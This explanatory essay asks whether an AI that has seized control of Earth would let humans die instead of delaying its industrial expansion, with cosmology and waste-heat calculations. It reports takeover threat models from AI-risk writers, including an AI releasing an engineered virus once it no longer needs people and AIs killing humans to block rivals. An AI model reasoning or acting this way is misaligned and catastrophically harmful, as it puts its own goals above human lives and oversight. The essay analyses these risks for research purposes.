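# Would a rapidly expanding AI kill humanity rather than accept a delay?

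## The argument and where it came from

Side-effect extinction is the death of all humans caused by an artificial intelligence pursuing other goals, when the AI neither wants people dead nor needs them gone to win. Writers on AI risk have long treated it as a likely result of building a system that is far more capable than people and does not care about them. In one version of the argument, an AI in control of Earth would expand its industry so quickly that the planet could no longer support human life. It would not slow down to prevent this, because it would lose resources elsewhere in the universe. Much of the disagreement arises because those resources are enormous in absolute terms but a tiny share of everything the AI could get.

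The argument has six premises:

1. An AI, or a group of AIs acting together, holds effectively all power over Earth's civilisation.
2. It wants resources, and it expands its industry as fast as it can to get them.
3. Industrial growth at that speed makes Earth lethal to humans.
4. Sparing the humans requires some delay to the expansion.
5. Delay costs the AI something, by its own values.
6. The AI values human survival less than it values what the delay would cost.

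So the AI does not wait, and the humans die.

The situation in premise 1 is usually called a takeover. Ryan Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) uses the word to mean that misaligned AIs seize effectively all power. This excludes cases where AIs gain that power through deals with humans that the AIs then largely honour. Greenblatt counts AIs as misaligned if they go egregiously against their developer's intentions and no other group of humans controls them.

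Saying that an AI "wants" something, as in premise 2, does not have to mean it has feelings. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2024) gives the example of the chess program Stockfish, which fights for every pawn without any emotion because its general search for winning positions leads it to do so. Energy and matter are similarly useful for almost any large goal. An AI could still be satisfied with few resources, but Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, gives two reasons to expect that at least one AI would not be. First, a company whose AI escaped into the woods to live off a single solar panel would consider that a failure and build another. Second, an AI with a hundred messy desires probably has at least one that it can always satisfy slightly better by using slightly more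 energy. Greenblatt accepts that some AIs might have no interest in fast growth, or might dislike change. But if several AIs share power and only some of them want to expand, he expects the expansion to happen anyway unless the AIs coordinate or the others fight to stop it.

Premise 3 depends on exponential growth. A quantity grows exponentially when it doubles over each period of a fixed length, so ten doublings multiply it about a thousandfold and twenty about a millionfold. Today's world economy takes decades to double. An economy in which robots build the factories that build more robots might take far less time, since it would not have to wait for workers to grow up.

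Nearly all the energy that industry uses ends up as waste heat, because engines lose some of it as heat and most of the useful work they do turns into heat later, through friction for example. A planet can lose that heat only by radiating it into space, and it has to get hotter to radiate more. In *Waste Heat and Habitability*, Balbi and Lingam (2024) calculate that energy use growing by about 1 per cent a year would make an Earth-like planet uninhabitable within roughly 1,000 years, and that switching to energy sources that emit no carbon would not remove the problem. Growth of 1 per cent a year for 1,000 years amounts to about 14 doublings, which would take 14 years in an economy that doubled every year.

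An AI could also kill people by building a Dyson swarm, a vast set of collectors that orbit the Sun and capture most of its light. A planet left in the swarm's shade would freeze. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares (2023) gives this as one of his main reasons for expecting an indifferent AI to kill everyone. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who replied under the post, thinks climate damage from rapid industrialisation is more plausible and matters much more. The climate damage would also come sooner, since an AI would have to build a great deal of industry before it could build the swarm.

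The delay in premise 4 arises because the AI would have to protect people before conditions on Earth became lethal. In Greenblatt's account, it could grow at full speed until it was able to build shelters, pause while it moved everyone into them, and then resume growing. Leaving the planet itself intact would take longer, because the AI would have to do more of its building in space.

Premise 5 draws on cosmology to explain why an AI with billions of years ahead of it would mind a pause. The space between groups of galaxies is expanding, and the expansion is speeding up. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2021) compares galaxies to marks on a rubber band being stretched. A probe heading for a distant galaxy has to cross a widening gap, and if it leaves too late, it could never arrive, even at the speed of light. By Ord's figures, a signal sent today at the speed of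 light could eventually reach galaxies that are now up to 16.5 billion light-years away. That limit shrinks by about one light-year every year, and around three galaxies a year pass beyond it permanently.

The reachable universe is all the matter that probes launched from Earth could ever reach. An AI's delay cost is what it loses, by its own values, when its expansion starts or proceeds later. For an AI that wants as much matter as possible, this is mainly the galaxies that the delay puts permanently out of reach.

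### Other ways an AI could kill everyone

People often run the side-effect argument together with two others that end in the same place.

An AI might kill people to win power or to keep it. A commenter under Greenblatt's post describes an AI only slightly more capable than humanity as a whole, which has to worry about people launching missiles, sabotaging it or building a competitor. In the commenter's scenario, once the AI has enough robots to maintain its own infrastructure, an engineered virus would remove that threat. Soares makes a related point about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. He argues that people who have just built one superintelligence could build another, and thinks getting rid of them would be easier than monitoring them indefinitely. A commenter on his piece disagrees, arguing that several AI guards for every human would not take many resources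 compared with feeding that human. These security motives would apply even if the AI lost nothing by waiting.

An AI might also want people dead, or want to do something to them that amounts to killing them. Humans appear throughout AI training data, so a misaligned AI could develop strong preferences about them. Greenblatt's example is an AI that rewires everyone's brain to approve of it, which he counts as death if done without consent. He considers all of these outcomes unlikely, partly because an AI that reflected on its values would probably end up caring about something less specific than the state of the people now alive.

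In side-effect extinction, human deaths serve none of the AI's goals. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, sort scenarios by whether anyone intended to kill, and illustrate the unintended kind with a story about farmland. Robots have become the main producers and consumers in the world economy. In region after region, covering fields with solar panels and machine infrastructure pays better than growing food, while pollution that does not bother machines builds up. People protest, but they have too little money and too few votes to change the outcome, and within a few years most of those who remain have starved. The machines come to dominate through ordinary commerce and elections, without any AI seizing power. The delay argument uses the same mechanism but assumes an AI that is already in charge and could stop the process.

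The distinction matters because, Greenblatt argues, an extremely small motivation to keep humans alive could be enough to prevent most deaths that are a side effect of industrial expansion, but would probably do little to reduce deaths from a takeover itself or from an AI that was hostile to people. Greenblatt reasons that an AI struggling for power has everything at stake, so a faint preference for keeping people alive would hardly outweigh a real chance of losing, while an AI that has already won risks only a delay.

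### Why total indifference settles the matter

Let *c* be how much the AI loses by delaying, and let *v* be how much human survival is worth to it, both measured by the AI's own values. The AI waits only if *v* is greater than *c*. If the AI is totally indifferent to human survival, *v* is zero, so it will not wait if delaying means any loss at all, whether a thousand galaxies or one.

*v* is zero only if the AI has no reason to keep people alive. It must not like them, have any use for them as trading partners or objects of study, or expect anyone else to reward it for sparing them. Soares assumes this strong condition in his post and considers only what would follow from it.

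A common objection is that the solar system is large, so an AI could mine asteroids and leave Earth alone. Soares replies that an indifferent AI could take the asteroids, the Sun and the biosphere, and would decide on each only by whether it yields more energy than it takes to extract. Yudkowsky's 2024 essay argues the same about sunlight, comparing the AI to a billionaire who does not give away a small sum just because he can afford to. In both arguments, the total amount of resources does not matter unless the AI has some reason to give up part of it. Soares gives the example of horses, whose numbers fell sharply once people had cars. Those that remain are kept largely because some people enjoy having them around.

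Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AIs do not care about us and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect". Greenblatt, who belongs to the other camp and is far more hopeful about the outcome, agrees that if AIs with effectively all power had no motive to keep humans alive, everyone would die, probably as a by-product of industrial expansion.

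Many people doubt that AIs will take over or that industry could grow so fast, and they have no reason to consider the later premises. The participants in this dispute grant the first three premises, at least for the sake of argument, and disagree about the rest. If *v* might be slightly above zero, the size of *c* matters a great deal. The last three premises then depend on how long the AI would have to wait, how much it would lose for each day or month of waiting, and whether it would care about people enough to accept a loss of that size.

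### How the dispute developed

The idea that an AI might kill humans for their raw materials is older than the argument about delay. Soares quotes an earlier remark by Yudkowsky that the AI does not hate you or love you, but "you are made of atoms which it can use for something else". In a 2023 post, Soares tried to gather the familiar replies to people who asked why an AI would bother to kill humans. The post already contained a brief version of the delay argument. He suggested that burning the biosphere for fuel would let an AI think faster or build its probes sooner, and so get to some galaxies before they moved out of reach.

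Christiano replied that sparing humanity would take such a small share of the available resources, something like a billionth or less, that even a tiny preference for or against human survival would outweigh it. He thought the energy in the biosphere was trivial even compared with the resources needed to keep Earth livable. He thought it possible that an AI that did not care at all about human survival would kill people for their resources, but he considered other causes of human deaths more likely, including war between rival AIs and killings by weaker AIs during a takeover.

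Soares answered that his post covered only AIs that are totally indifferent to humans, and he added a sentence at the top saying so. He acknowledged that the case for expecting everyone to die also depends on AIs being unlikely to care about us, which he believes they are. He thinks that making an AI care about humans even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as the AI grows more capable and reflects on its values, is almost as hard as the entire problem of alignment.

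Yudkowsky's essay on sunlight followed in 2024, aimed at people who favour building AI quickly and had argued that a superintelligence would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so big. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, part of the book's online supplement, says the most likely outcome of rushing into smarter-than-human AI is that the AI "consumes the Earth for resources in pursuit ..." and wipes out humanity along the way. In notes published while people were discussing the book, Greenblatt argued that human extinction after a takeover is possible but far from certain, because a patient AI would give up so little by sparing people.

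Several of those involved think the answer makes little difference to what anyone should do. Greenblatt expects a takeover to leave humanity powerless and the future much worse even if everyone survives, and Christiano considers the chance of billions of deaths unacceptable whether it is 10 per cent or 90. A commenter on Soares's post disagreed, arguing that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. Anyone who tells the public that AI will almost certainly kill them, the commenter wrote, should therefore have good grounds for that particular claim.

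## How much of the reachable universe a delay costs

While an AI waits, some galaxies move permanently out of its reach, and stars everywhere burn fuel that it could have used. Given the measured expansion of the universe, the first of these losses is about 2 parts in 10 billion of the matter the AI could ever reach for a one-year delay.

### Deriving the yearly loss

Cosmologists describe the expansion with a scale factor, *a*(*t*), which is the size of space at time *t* relative to its size today. The scale factor is 1 now and will be 2 when the gaps between groups of galaxies have doubled. Dividing an ordinary distance by the scale factor gives a comoving distance. Two galaxies that move apart only because space is expanding stay the same comoving distance apart, so we can use comoving distance to work out how many galaxies a probe can reach.

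A probe travelling at almost the speed of light covers about one light-year of ordinary distance each year. Today that is also one light-year of comoving distance. Once the gaps have doubled, it will be only half a light-year, and the probe's yearly progress keeps shrinking towards zero after that. Adding up all the yearly steps gives a finite total, the reach *R*:

*R* = ∫ d*t* / *a*(*t*), from the launch date to the infinite future

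Distances here are in light-years and times in years, so the speed of light is 1. Ord calculated that *R* is 16.5 billion light-years for a launch today. Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, gets 16.6 billion from slightly different measurements. Heyl, in *The Long-Term Future of Space Travel*, puts the furthest galaxy a rocket could reach at a redshift of 1.7, close to Ord's 1.8. Redshift measures how much the universe's expansion has stretched a galaxy's light by the time it arrives here.

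Launching a year later removes the first step from the sum and leaves all the others unchanged. Since *a* is 1 today, that first step is one light-year, so *R* falls by one light-year. The AI loses a thin shell at the outer edge of a sphere. The shell's volume is the sphere's surface area times one light-year, or 4π*R*², and the sphere's volume is 4π*R*³/3. Dividing the first by the second gives the fractional loss:

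3 / *R* = 3 / 16.5 billion ≈ 1.8 in 10 billion per year

Matter is spread fairly evenly over distances this large, so the share of matter lost is the same as the share of volume lost. Ord rounds the yearly loss to one part in 5 billion. He estimates that the reachable universe contains about 17.5 billion galaxies, which gives the loss of roughly three galaxies a year mentioned earlier.

Even a delay of millions of years would lose little of the reachable universe. In Ord's calculations, waiting a million years loses about 0.02 per cent of the reachable galaxies, waiting 50 million years loses 1 per cent, and waiting a billion years loses about a fifth. After 150 billion years, only the 55 or so galaxies of the Local Group, which gravity holds together, are still within reach. Ord concludes that a civilisation that wanted to settle the universe would "not really" have cause to rush.

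### From one day to three years

The delays at issue in the argument about human survival are much shorter than a million years. Applying the yearly rate to them gives these losses:

| Delay | Share of reachable matter lost | Equivalent to one part in | Galaxies lost, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 5 in 10 trillion | 2 trillion | 0.009 |
| One month | 1.5 in 100 billion | 66 billion | 0.27 |
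| One year | 1.8 in 10 billion | 5.5 billion | 3.2 |
| Three years | 5.5 in 10 billion | 1.8 billion | 9.5 |

The galaxy counts are averages. Ord notes that a whole group or cluster of galaxies passes out of reach together, so the AI might lose no galaxies during a particular month's delay, or dozens at once.

Christiano guessed that killing humans would gain an AI between a trillionth and a billionth of its resources. The AI would lose a trillionth of the reachable universe by delaying about two days, and a billionth by delaying about five and a half years.

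In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt estimates that sparing people would lose the AI well under one billionth of the reachable universe, assuming the delay would probably be less than a month and very likely less than a year. This is consistent with the table, in which a month's delay loses about 0.015 billionths and a year's delay loses less than 0.2 billionths. He also suggests that keeping people alive only as uploads (scanned brains run as software) might lose around a trillionth, which would correspond to a delay of about two days.

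These lost galaxies are also the ones the AI would have reached last. Ord calculates that light leaving now would reach half of the reachable galaxies within 30 billion years and 99 per cent within 100 billion. A short delay removes a shell at the very edge, which even light would take roughly 400 billion years or more to reach. Some stars would still be shining there, since the smallest red dwarfs burn for trillions of years. But only a patient AI, one that values a resource about equally whether it comes soon or in billions of years, would value those galaxies at close to their full worth.

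### Slower probes

Real probes would travel more slowly than light. A probe that keeps up a steady fraction *f* of light speed gets *f* times as far as light would, so the volume it can reach is proportional to the cube of *f*. At a tenth of light speed, the AI could reach only a thousandth of the matter it could reach at light speed.

The share lost to each year of delay hardly changes, though. The distance lost per year and the total reach both shrink by the factor *f*, so *f* cancels out of their ratio. Ord finds very similar proportions for all speeds from 2 per cent of light speed upwards. Below that, a probe cannot travel far enough for the galaxies within its reach to be roughly evenly spread, so the share depends on which galaxies are nearby. Below about 0.2 per cent, the probe might not escape the Milky Way.

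The same cancellation applies to an AI that wants its distant colonies to report back. In Olson's analysis, the outward journey and any returning signal must share the same total reach. If the probes travel at nearly light speed, only colonies in the inner half of the distance can get a signal home, so seven-eighths of the settled volume can never contact the home galaxy. An AI that cared only about results it could use at home would therefore have an eighth as much to gain, but would still lose the same share of it with each year of delay.

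The expansion of space slows anything that coasts, so a coasting object can cover only a limited comoving distance, even in unlimited time. *Seven Novel Observational Tests of General Relativity* (2022) puts the speed a coasting object needs to get beyond the Virgo cluster of galaxies at over 1 per cent of light speed, which is a hundred times faster than the chemical rockets launched so far. An AI could avoid the slowdown by breaking the journey into shorter trips and accelerating again at each stop.

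Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, worked out how a civilisation could send probes directly to every galaxy within reach. A fixed launcher, such as an electromagnetic gun, gives the probes their initial speed. They then coast, so they need rockets and fuel only for braking. Each probe delivers a replicator, a small machine that builds copies of itself and whatever else it needs from local material. The launcher runs on power from a Dyson swarm, which they would build from the planet Mercury and which would turn a third of the Sun's output into usable energy.

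The table gives their results for a replicator weighing 30 grams, with the distances converted to light-years.

| Launch speed (share of light speed) | Braking rocket | Furthest distance reached | Bright galaxies reached | Launch energy, as running time of the swarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | Nuclear fission | 4.0 billion light-years | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| 80 per cent | Nuclear fusion | 7.6 billion light-years | 762 million | 6 hours |
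| 99 per cent | Antimatter | 13.3 billion light-years | 4.13 billion | 2.3 hours |

The fusion launch takes longest because each of its probes weighs 15 tonnes, compared with 5 kilograms for an antimatter probe. These galaxy counts are lower than Ord's partly because the probes coast and partly because Armstrong and Sandberg counted only bright galaxies. Coasting barely affects the share lost to delay, which stays close to 2 in 10 billion a year. An AI that launched probes at 99 per cent of light speed would lose a little under one bright galaxy for each year of delay. At 50 per cent, it would lose one in almost 50 years.

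Thirty grams is an optimistic weight for a machine that has to rebuild a civilisation. Armstrong and Sandberg take 500 tonnes as a reasonable upper limit, based on a 1980 design for a self-replicating probe. With that payload, the launches would use all of the swarm's power for 900 to 11,400 years, depending on the braking rocket. If the AI spread its launches evenly over 11,400 years, the average probe would leave 5,700 years late, and the AI would lose about one part in a million of the reachable universe, tens of thousands of times more than it would lose by pausing for a month. The AI could shorten the wait by using other stars, or by sending probes to clusters of galaxies and spreading out from there, which Armstrong and Sandberg think could cut the energy needed by a factor of a hundred or a thousand.

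Speed also matters far more than an early start. Raising the probes' speed from 80 to 99 per cent of light speed multiplies the number of galaxies reached by more than five. *To reduce astronomical waste*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, considers a civilisation that keeps researching before it launches, because its later, faster probes would overtake any slow ones sent earlier. Sandberg (2018) finds in *Space races* that expanding slowly nearby is an effective way to gather resources for fast launches to distant places. To make up for a month's delay, the AI would only have to use the time to make its probes faster by about one part in 200 billion.

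### Starlight that goes to waste

A delay also makes the AI arrive later at every galaxy it does reach. By then, the stars there will have radiated more of their energy into empty space.

The loss from a delay depends partly on what the AI can use as fuel. A star like the Sun shines for about 10 billion years, so a year's delay wastes around one part in 10 billion of its lifetime output. If the AI could collect only starlight, this waste would increase the loss from a delay by roughly half. The increase would be smaller for small stars, which burn far more slowly.

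Starlight is a tiny part of the energy in a star, however. Ord estimates that stars will turn less than 0.1 per cent of their mass into light, while matter spiralling into a black hole releases 5.7 per cent. The Sun radiates about 7 parts in 100 trillion of its mass each year, so an AI that could use black holes would lose only about one part in a trillion of a Sun-like star's usable energy for each year of delay. It would lose more than a hundred times as much because the expansion of the universe carries galaxies out of reach. Ord concludes that if a civilisation can harness any reasonable fraction of the energy in ordinary matter, the starlight lost before it arrives is insignificant.

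An AI that wanted computation might not use the energy straight away. Landauer's principle, a physical law, sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, and that minimum is proportional to temperature. As space expands, the faint radiation that fills it cools. Ord calculates that it will be a trillionth as warm in 500 billion years, when the same energy could power a trillion times as much computing. He treats this as an upper limit because it may be impossible for any hardware to work at such temperatures, and he notes that other researchers have questioned the strategy of waiting. If waiting does work, the best plan for such an AI is to gather fuel and leave it unused for hundreds of billions of years.

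### Why a pause does not shrink the final total

A month's delay can look like a large loss for an economy that grows exponentially. If the AI's industry doubles every year, a one-month pause leaves it about 6 per cent smaller on any later date than it would have been. If the industry doubles every month, the same pause leaves it half as large. If waiting really meant giving up 6 per cent or half of everything, the AI would need a strong reason to wait.

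But exponential growth has limits, and the pause does not change them. By Ord's figures, humanity uses about 12 trillion watts of power and the Sun gives off about 4 × 10²⁶ watts. Growing from one to the other takes about 45 doublings. With one doubling a year, the AI captures the Sun's entire output after 45 years, or after 45 years and one month if it pauses. Either way, it ends up with the same Sun and planets and launches the same probes.

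The pause delays everything the AI does afterwards by one month but otherwise leaves its growth unchanged. The AI loses only the shell of galaxies that passes out of reach that month and a little starlight. The gap of 6 per cent or one half would matter if a rival kept growing during the pause, but an AI that already holds all the power on Earth has no rival there.

Unlike a single pause, slower growth adds to the delay with every doubling. If the AI stretched each doubling from 12 months to 13, it would be 45 months late after 45 doublings. To keep the delay short, it would have to slow down only while its growth endangered people.

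The delay to the launches could also be shorter than the pause. The AI could keep designing probes while its factories stood idle, and if the launches were waiting on the design work, the pause wouldn't delay them at all. It might also be able to send some probes before pausing. By Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, launching one antimatter probe takes about as much energy as humanity now uses in five days, including the half that the launcher wastes, and they would send 40 probes to each galaxy in case some hit dust on the way. An economy a thousand times larger than today's could power 40 such launches in a few hours. Only the probes aimed at the very edge of the reachable universe would need to leave promptly, so the AI could send those first.

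### Bostrom on speed and safety

The best-known argument about what is lost through delay concerns humanity's future. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated how many potential human lives are lost for every second that people put off settling the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes our own.

Bostrom assumed that the supercluster has 10¹³ stars, that a computer built around each star could carry out 10⁴² operations per second, and that simulating a human mind takes about 10¹⁷ operations per second. Those computers could run 10³⁸ minds at once. Each century of delay therefore loses about 10³⁸ potential lives, which he gives as roughly 10²⁹ per second. His more cautious estimate leaves out simulated people and assumes 10 billion biological humans around each star, and it still gives a loss of more than 10 trillion potential lives per second.

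Bostrom concluded that a utilitarian who wants to maximise total well-being should put safety ahead of speed, even though these numbers seem to be a reason to hurry as much as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, while the delays that people could cause or prevent last for years or decades. A catastrophe that prevented settlement altogether would mean losing the entire future. Bostrom estimated that reducing the risk of such a catastrophe by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. If the value of the future were spread evenly over a billion years, for example, 10 million years would be 1 per cent of it. By Ord's calculations, the delay could be even longer, because it takes about 50 million years for 1 per cent of the reachable galaxies to move out of reach.

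Bostrom used "astronomical waste" to mean the loss from a late expansion, but a forum reference entry also called *Astronomical waste* points out that people who cite the phrase usually mean the loss from an expansion that fails or goes wrong. A patient AI would lose everything if its expansion failed, but only 1.5 parts in 100 billion if it were delayed by a month.

Bostrom's reasoning about human lives also applies to any goal that adds up over space and does not count for much less when it is achieved later. An AI that wants as much matter as possible has such a goal. It should accept a month's delay for any precaution that raises its chance of a successful expansion by more than 1.5 in 100 billion. It would have good reason to spend much longer than a month looking for mistakes before sending out billions of copies of itself that it could never recall.

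Sparing humans brings no such benefit by itself, and it can even add risk. If leaving them alive gave the AI even a one-in-a-billion chance of losing everything, the expected loss would be about 66 times the loss from the month's delay. A patient AI's decision could therefore depend much more on how safe it felt than on how many galaxies it would lose.

### The assumptions behind the figures

The calculation assumes that the AI values resources linearly, so twice as much matter is worth twice as much to it and a delay loses it exactly the share given in the table. If each extra galaxy added less value than the one before, losing the last few would matter even less. That doesn't settle whether a linear AI would consider its loss small. A commenter under *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* objects that a galaxy is still an entire galaxy, with a hundred billion stars, even when it is only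 a billionth of the total.

The figures also leave out alien civilisations. Olson leaves them out too, but says that collisions with other expanding civilisations are possible and perhaps quite likely. If aliens were spreading towards us, the AI's expansion would end where the two met, and a late start would let the aliens take more of the space between. With both sides moving at nearly light speed, each year of delay would move the meeting point about half a light-year closer to us. If they met a billion light-years away in every direction, the AI would lose about 1.5 parts in a billion per year. This is eight times the share it would lose in an empty universe, though the total it could reach would be thousands of times smaller.

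The least certain assumption is that the dark energy driving the universe's expansion has a constant density. Ord takes this from the standard cosmological model, which he describes as well supported but not settled. Measurements available in 2021 put the key parameter, *w*, within about 10 per cent of the standard value of −1. If *w* is somewhat higher but still below −1/3, the expansion continues to accelerate and the results are roughly the same. At −1/3 or above, Heyl and Ord agree that there is no limit to how far a probe could get, so a delay would not put any galaxy permanently out of reach. If *w* is below −1, the universe eventually tears itself apart in what physicists call the Big Rip, and an AI would have much less time.

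Small errors in the cosmology make little difference. A month's delay would shrink the reachable universe by a billionth only if its radius were as small as about 250 million light-years, 1/66 of Ord's figure.

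## How industrial growth would make Earth uninhabitable

How soon industrial growth would make Earth lethal to humans depends on how fast an automated economy can grow and where it gets its power. Industry could make much of the planet too hot for people in about 11 years if it doubled every year, or in under eight months if it doubled every 16 days.

### How fast automated industry could double

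Extra factories are of little use today because nobody would be available to staff them. People therefore consume about four-fifths of what they produce and use most of the rest to replace worn-out equipment (Binder 2026, *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*). If robots did all the work, an economy could put most of its output into more robots, power plants and factories.

In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Davidson and Hadshar estimate that such an economy would at first double its stock of robots in about a year. They use two calculations. The first is that American manufacturers produce goods each year worth about half as much as the buildings and machines they use, so they could duplicate those buildings and machines in about two years, or less if AI ran them better. The second is that a humanoid robot that cost $100,000 and worked day and night could do about $240,000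 worth of work a year, which would pay for it in five months. Building new factories in a hurry would lengthen that to a year or two, while free planning and design by AI would shorten it again.

Growth would then speed up as robots became cheaper to make. Based on how costs have fallen in other industries, Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double between one and five times before the growth rate itself doubles. They put the fastest possible doubling time for robots at days or weeks, judging from fruit flies, which can double their numbers in days, and rats, which take about six weeks. They call the piece a rough research note and say they are less confident than usual in its methods.

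Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, uses government accounts instead. Input-output tables record what every industry buys from every other, such as the electricity, ore and machining that go into aluminium. Other tables list the buildings and machines that each industry owns. In his series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder takes American data for 398 sectors, replaces all the workers with robots and computers, and calculates the fastest growth at which the economy could still supply everything it needs. If nothing goes to consumers, that growth rate *g* satisfies

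*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*

where *x* lists the yearly output of every sector. *Ax* is what the sectors use up in production, *Dx* replaces worn-out equipment, and *gBx* is the new equipment they need in order to grow. In an economy with a single product, suppose each dollar of yearly output required a dollar's worth of machinery, and 70 cents of that output remained after running costs and repairs. The economy could then grow at a rate of 0.7 a year and would double in about a year.

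Binder estimates that an economy using present production methods could double in nine months to 1.2 years, allowing for robots, computers, poorer ores and construction time. An economy that reinvested only half its output would double in about 20 months, and one that gave up fossil fuels would take closer to two years. Growth this fast would take several years to reach, because today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double for the first time and two more to double again.

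In a later part of the series, Binder examines how far better technology could speed this up. He concentrates on energy payback time, the time a power source takes to produce the energy used to make it. For today's solar panels that is about a year, largely because manufacturers build them to last for decades. Binder designs a panel that would last only one year, a plastic film weighing about 100 grams per square metre that robots would unroll over the ground. With batteries and 1,000 kilometres of power lines, the system would have an energy payback time of about ten days. Once he includes the factories and construction and transport time, the shortest doubling time for his designs is between about ten days and a month. The version with batteries and long power lines doubles in 16 days.

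That figure limits how fast the energy supply could grow, and the rest of the economy might grow more slowly. In the tables for today's industry, making energy free would cut the doubling time only from about seven months to five and a half, ignoring construction delays. Machine tools and steel would then hold growth back. Binder thinks robots and computer chips could be harder to speed up than power because they need long and complicated supply chains. His panels would exhaust known reserves of iodine and caesium at around 100 terawatts (trillion watts), less than three doublings above current energy use, unless the AI changed the design or found new sources. He used an AI model to estimate what the factories would be made of.

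Very few people have done work of this kind. *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (Epoch AI, 2026) argues that forecasters have thought hard about how capable AI might become but hardly at all about how difficult particular technologies are to build. Epoch AI knows of only one public analysis that works out the engineering with explicit assumptions about AI, Binder's work on energy. It considers the comparison with fruit flies weak evidence because nobody knows whether it applies to machines. Epoch AI still thinks very fast growth is possible and wants more people to do these calculations.

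Doubling every year therefore has reasonable support from existing industry, provided AI and robots can replace all the workers, but the estimate of 16 days rests on one person's design for one part of the economy.

### Waste heat

Humanity uses energy at a rate of about 18 terawatts. Ord's figure was 12 terawatts and Balbi and Lingam's works out at about 20, a difference of less than one doubling. Earth receives about 173,000 terawatts of sunlight. Starting from 18 terawatts, industry's heat output would reach 1 per cent of incoming sunlight after 6.6 doublings and equal it after 13.2. This would take about 7 and 13 years if output doubled every year, or about 105 and 212 days if it doubled every 16 days.

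The Stefan-Boltzmann law, by which a body radiates energy in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature, gives the resulting warming. Earth reflects about 30 per cent of the sunlight that reaches it, and only the other 70 per cent warms it. Averaged over the whole surface, Earth receives 340 watts per square metre and absorbs 238. If industry adds *Q* watts per square metre, the warming is

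Δ*T* = *T*₀ × [(1 + *Q*/238)^(1/4) − 1]

where *T*₀ is today's average surface temperature, 288 kelvin or 15 °C. This is Balbi and Lingam's formula with Earth's values filled in. The table applies it to the temperature thresholds that they take from earlier research and to the two points already mentioned.

| Average warming | Consequence | Heat added, as a share of sunlight striking Earth | Doublings from 18 terawatts | Time if doubling every year | Time if doubling every 16 days |
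|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 °C | Comparable to recent global warming | 1% | 6.6 | 7 years | 105 days |
| 6 °C | Possible collapse of biodiversity worldwide | 6% | 9.2 | 9 years | 147 days |
| 12 °C | Large regions too hot for people and most other mammals | 12% | 10.2 | 10 years | 164 days |
| 42 °C | Planet starts losing its water to space | 51% | 12.3 | 12 years | 196 days |
| 72 °C | Average surface temperature of about 87 °C | 100% | 13.2 | 13 years | 212 days |

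People cool themselves by sweating. Where the air is hot and humid enough, sweat stops evaporating, and even a healthy person resting in the shade dies within hours. Warming of 12 °C would therefore make large regions uninhabitable. Crops and livestock would be failing well before warming reached that level.

The formula leaves out how the climate amplifies warming. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat, and melting ice exposes darker ground and sea. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimates that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air, which traps about 4 extra watts per square metre, eventually warms the planet by about 3 °C. At that rate, industrial heat equal to 1 per cent of sunlight would cause about 2.6 °C of warming instead of 1 °C, and 16 watts per square metre would be enough to reach the 12 °C threshold, instead of 42. Industry would reach it between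 one and two doublings sooner. Balbi and Lingam also think their formula underestimates the warming. For the heat that climate modellers expect over the United States and western Europe in 2100, it gives 0.36 °C of warming, while detailed simulations give 0.44 to 0.54 °C.

The oceans, by contrast, delay the warming because they heat up slowly. The table gives the temperature that Earth would eventually settle at, but industry that doubled every 16 days would not give it time to settle. The following estimates assume that the heat spreads through the air and the top 50 metres of the sea. If industry doubled every year, the slow warming of the sea would roughly cancel the amplifying effects, and the planet would be 12 °C warmer after about 11 years. If it doubled every 16 days, the same warming would take nearly 15 doublings, or just under eight months. The land would heat up faster than this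 average, especially near the factories. Waste heat already makes large cities noticeably warmer.

More efficient machines would not help for long. If the AI somehow cut its waste heat to a tenth, 3.3 further doublings of industry would bring the heat back to its previous level. That would take about three years at one doubling a year, or 53 days at the faster rate.

Boiling the oceans would take much more energy. They contain about 1.4 × 10²¹ kilograms of water. Heating a kilogram of seawater to boiling point and turning it into steam takes about 2.6 million joules, so the total is roughly 4 × 10²⁷ joules. Industry that produced as much heat as all the sunlight striking Earth would need about 700 years to supply this, even if none of the heat escaped. With exponential growth, it would take about 22 years if industry doubled every year, or 14 months if it doubled every 16 days. In both cases,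 heat would have killed people when industry was still thousands of times smaller.

By then, the heat would also cause problems for the AI's own machines, because electronics work badly when hot and factories need somewhere cooler to send their heat. Even an AI that did not care about people would probably want to move most of its industry into space before the oceans boiled.

### Different power sources, different dangers

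The heat calculation applies to energy that would not otherwise have reached Earth's surface, and so adds to the heat the Sun already supplies. Nuclear fission and fusion release energy stored in atoms. Beamed power, which collectors in space gather and send to the ground, brings in sunlight that would have missed the planet.

Solar panels on the ground mostly use sunlight that would have warmed the ground anyway. They add heat only because they reflect less light than the surface they cover. In Balbi and Lingam's model, covering the entire planet with perfectly black panels would warm it by about 27 °C. Covering all the land but none of the sea would warm it by 8 or 9 °C. Even that is probably too high, because much of the light that Earth reflects bounces off clouds, which the panels would not darken.

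The panels would take up the land that people need for food before they overheated anyone. Binder's panels would deliver about 40 watts per square metre on average, so covering all the land on Earth would yield about 6,000 terawatts. Industry would need that much after 8.4 doublings from today's energy use. Going from a quarter of the land to all of it would take two years if energy use doubled yearly, or about a month if it doubled every 16 days. An AI could start with deserts and then float panels on the sea, but each doubling would need as much new area as the panels already covered.

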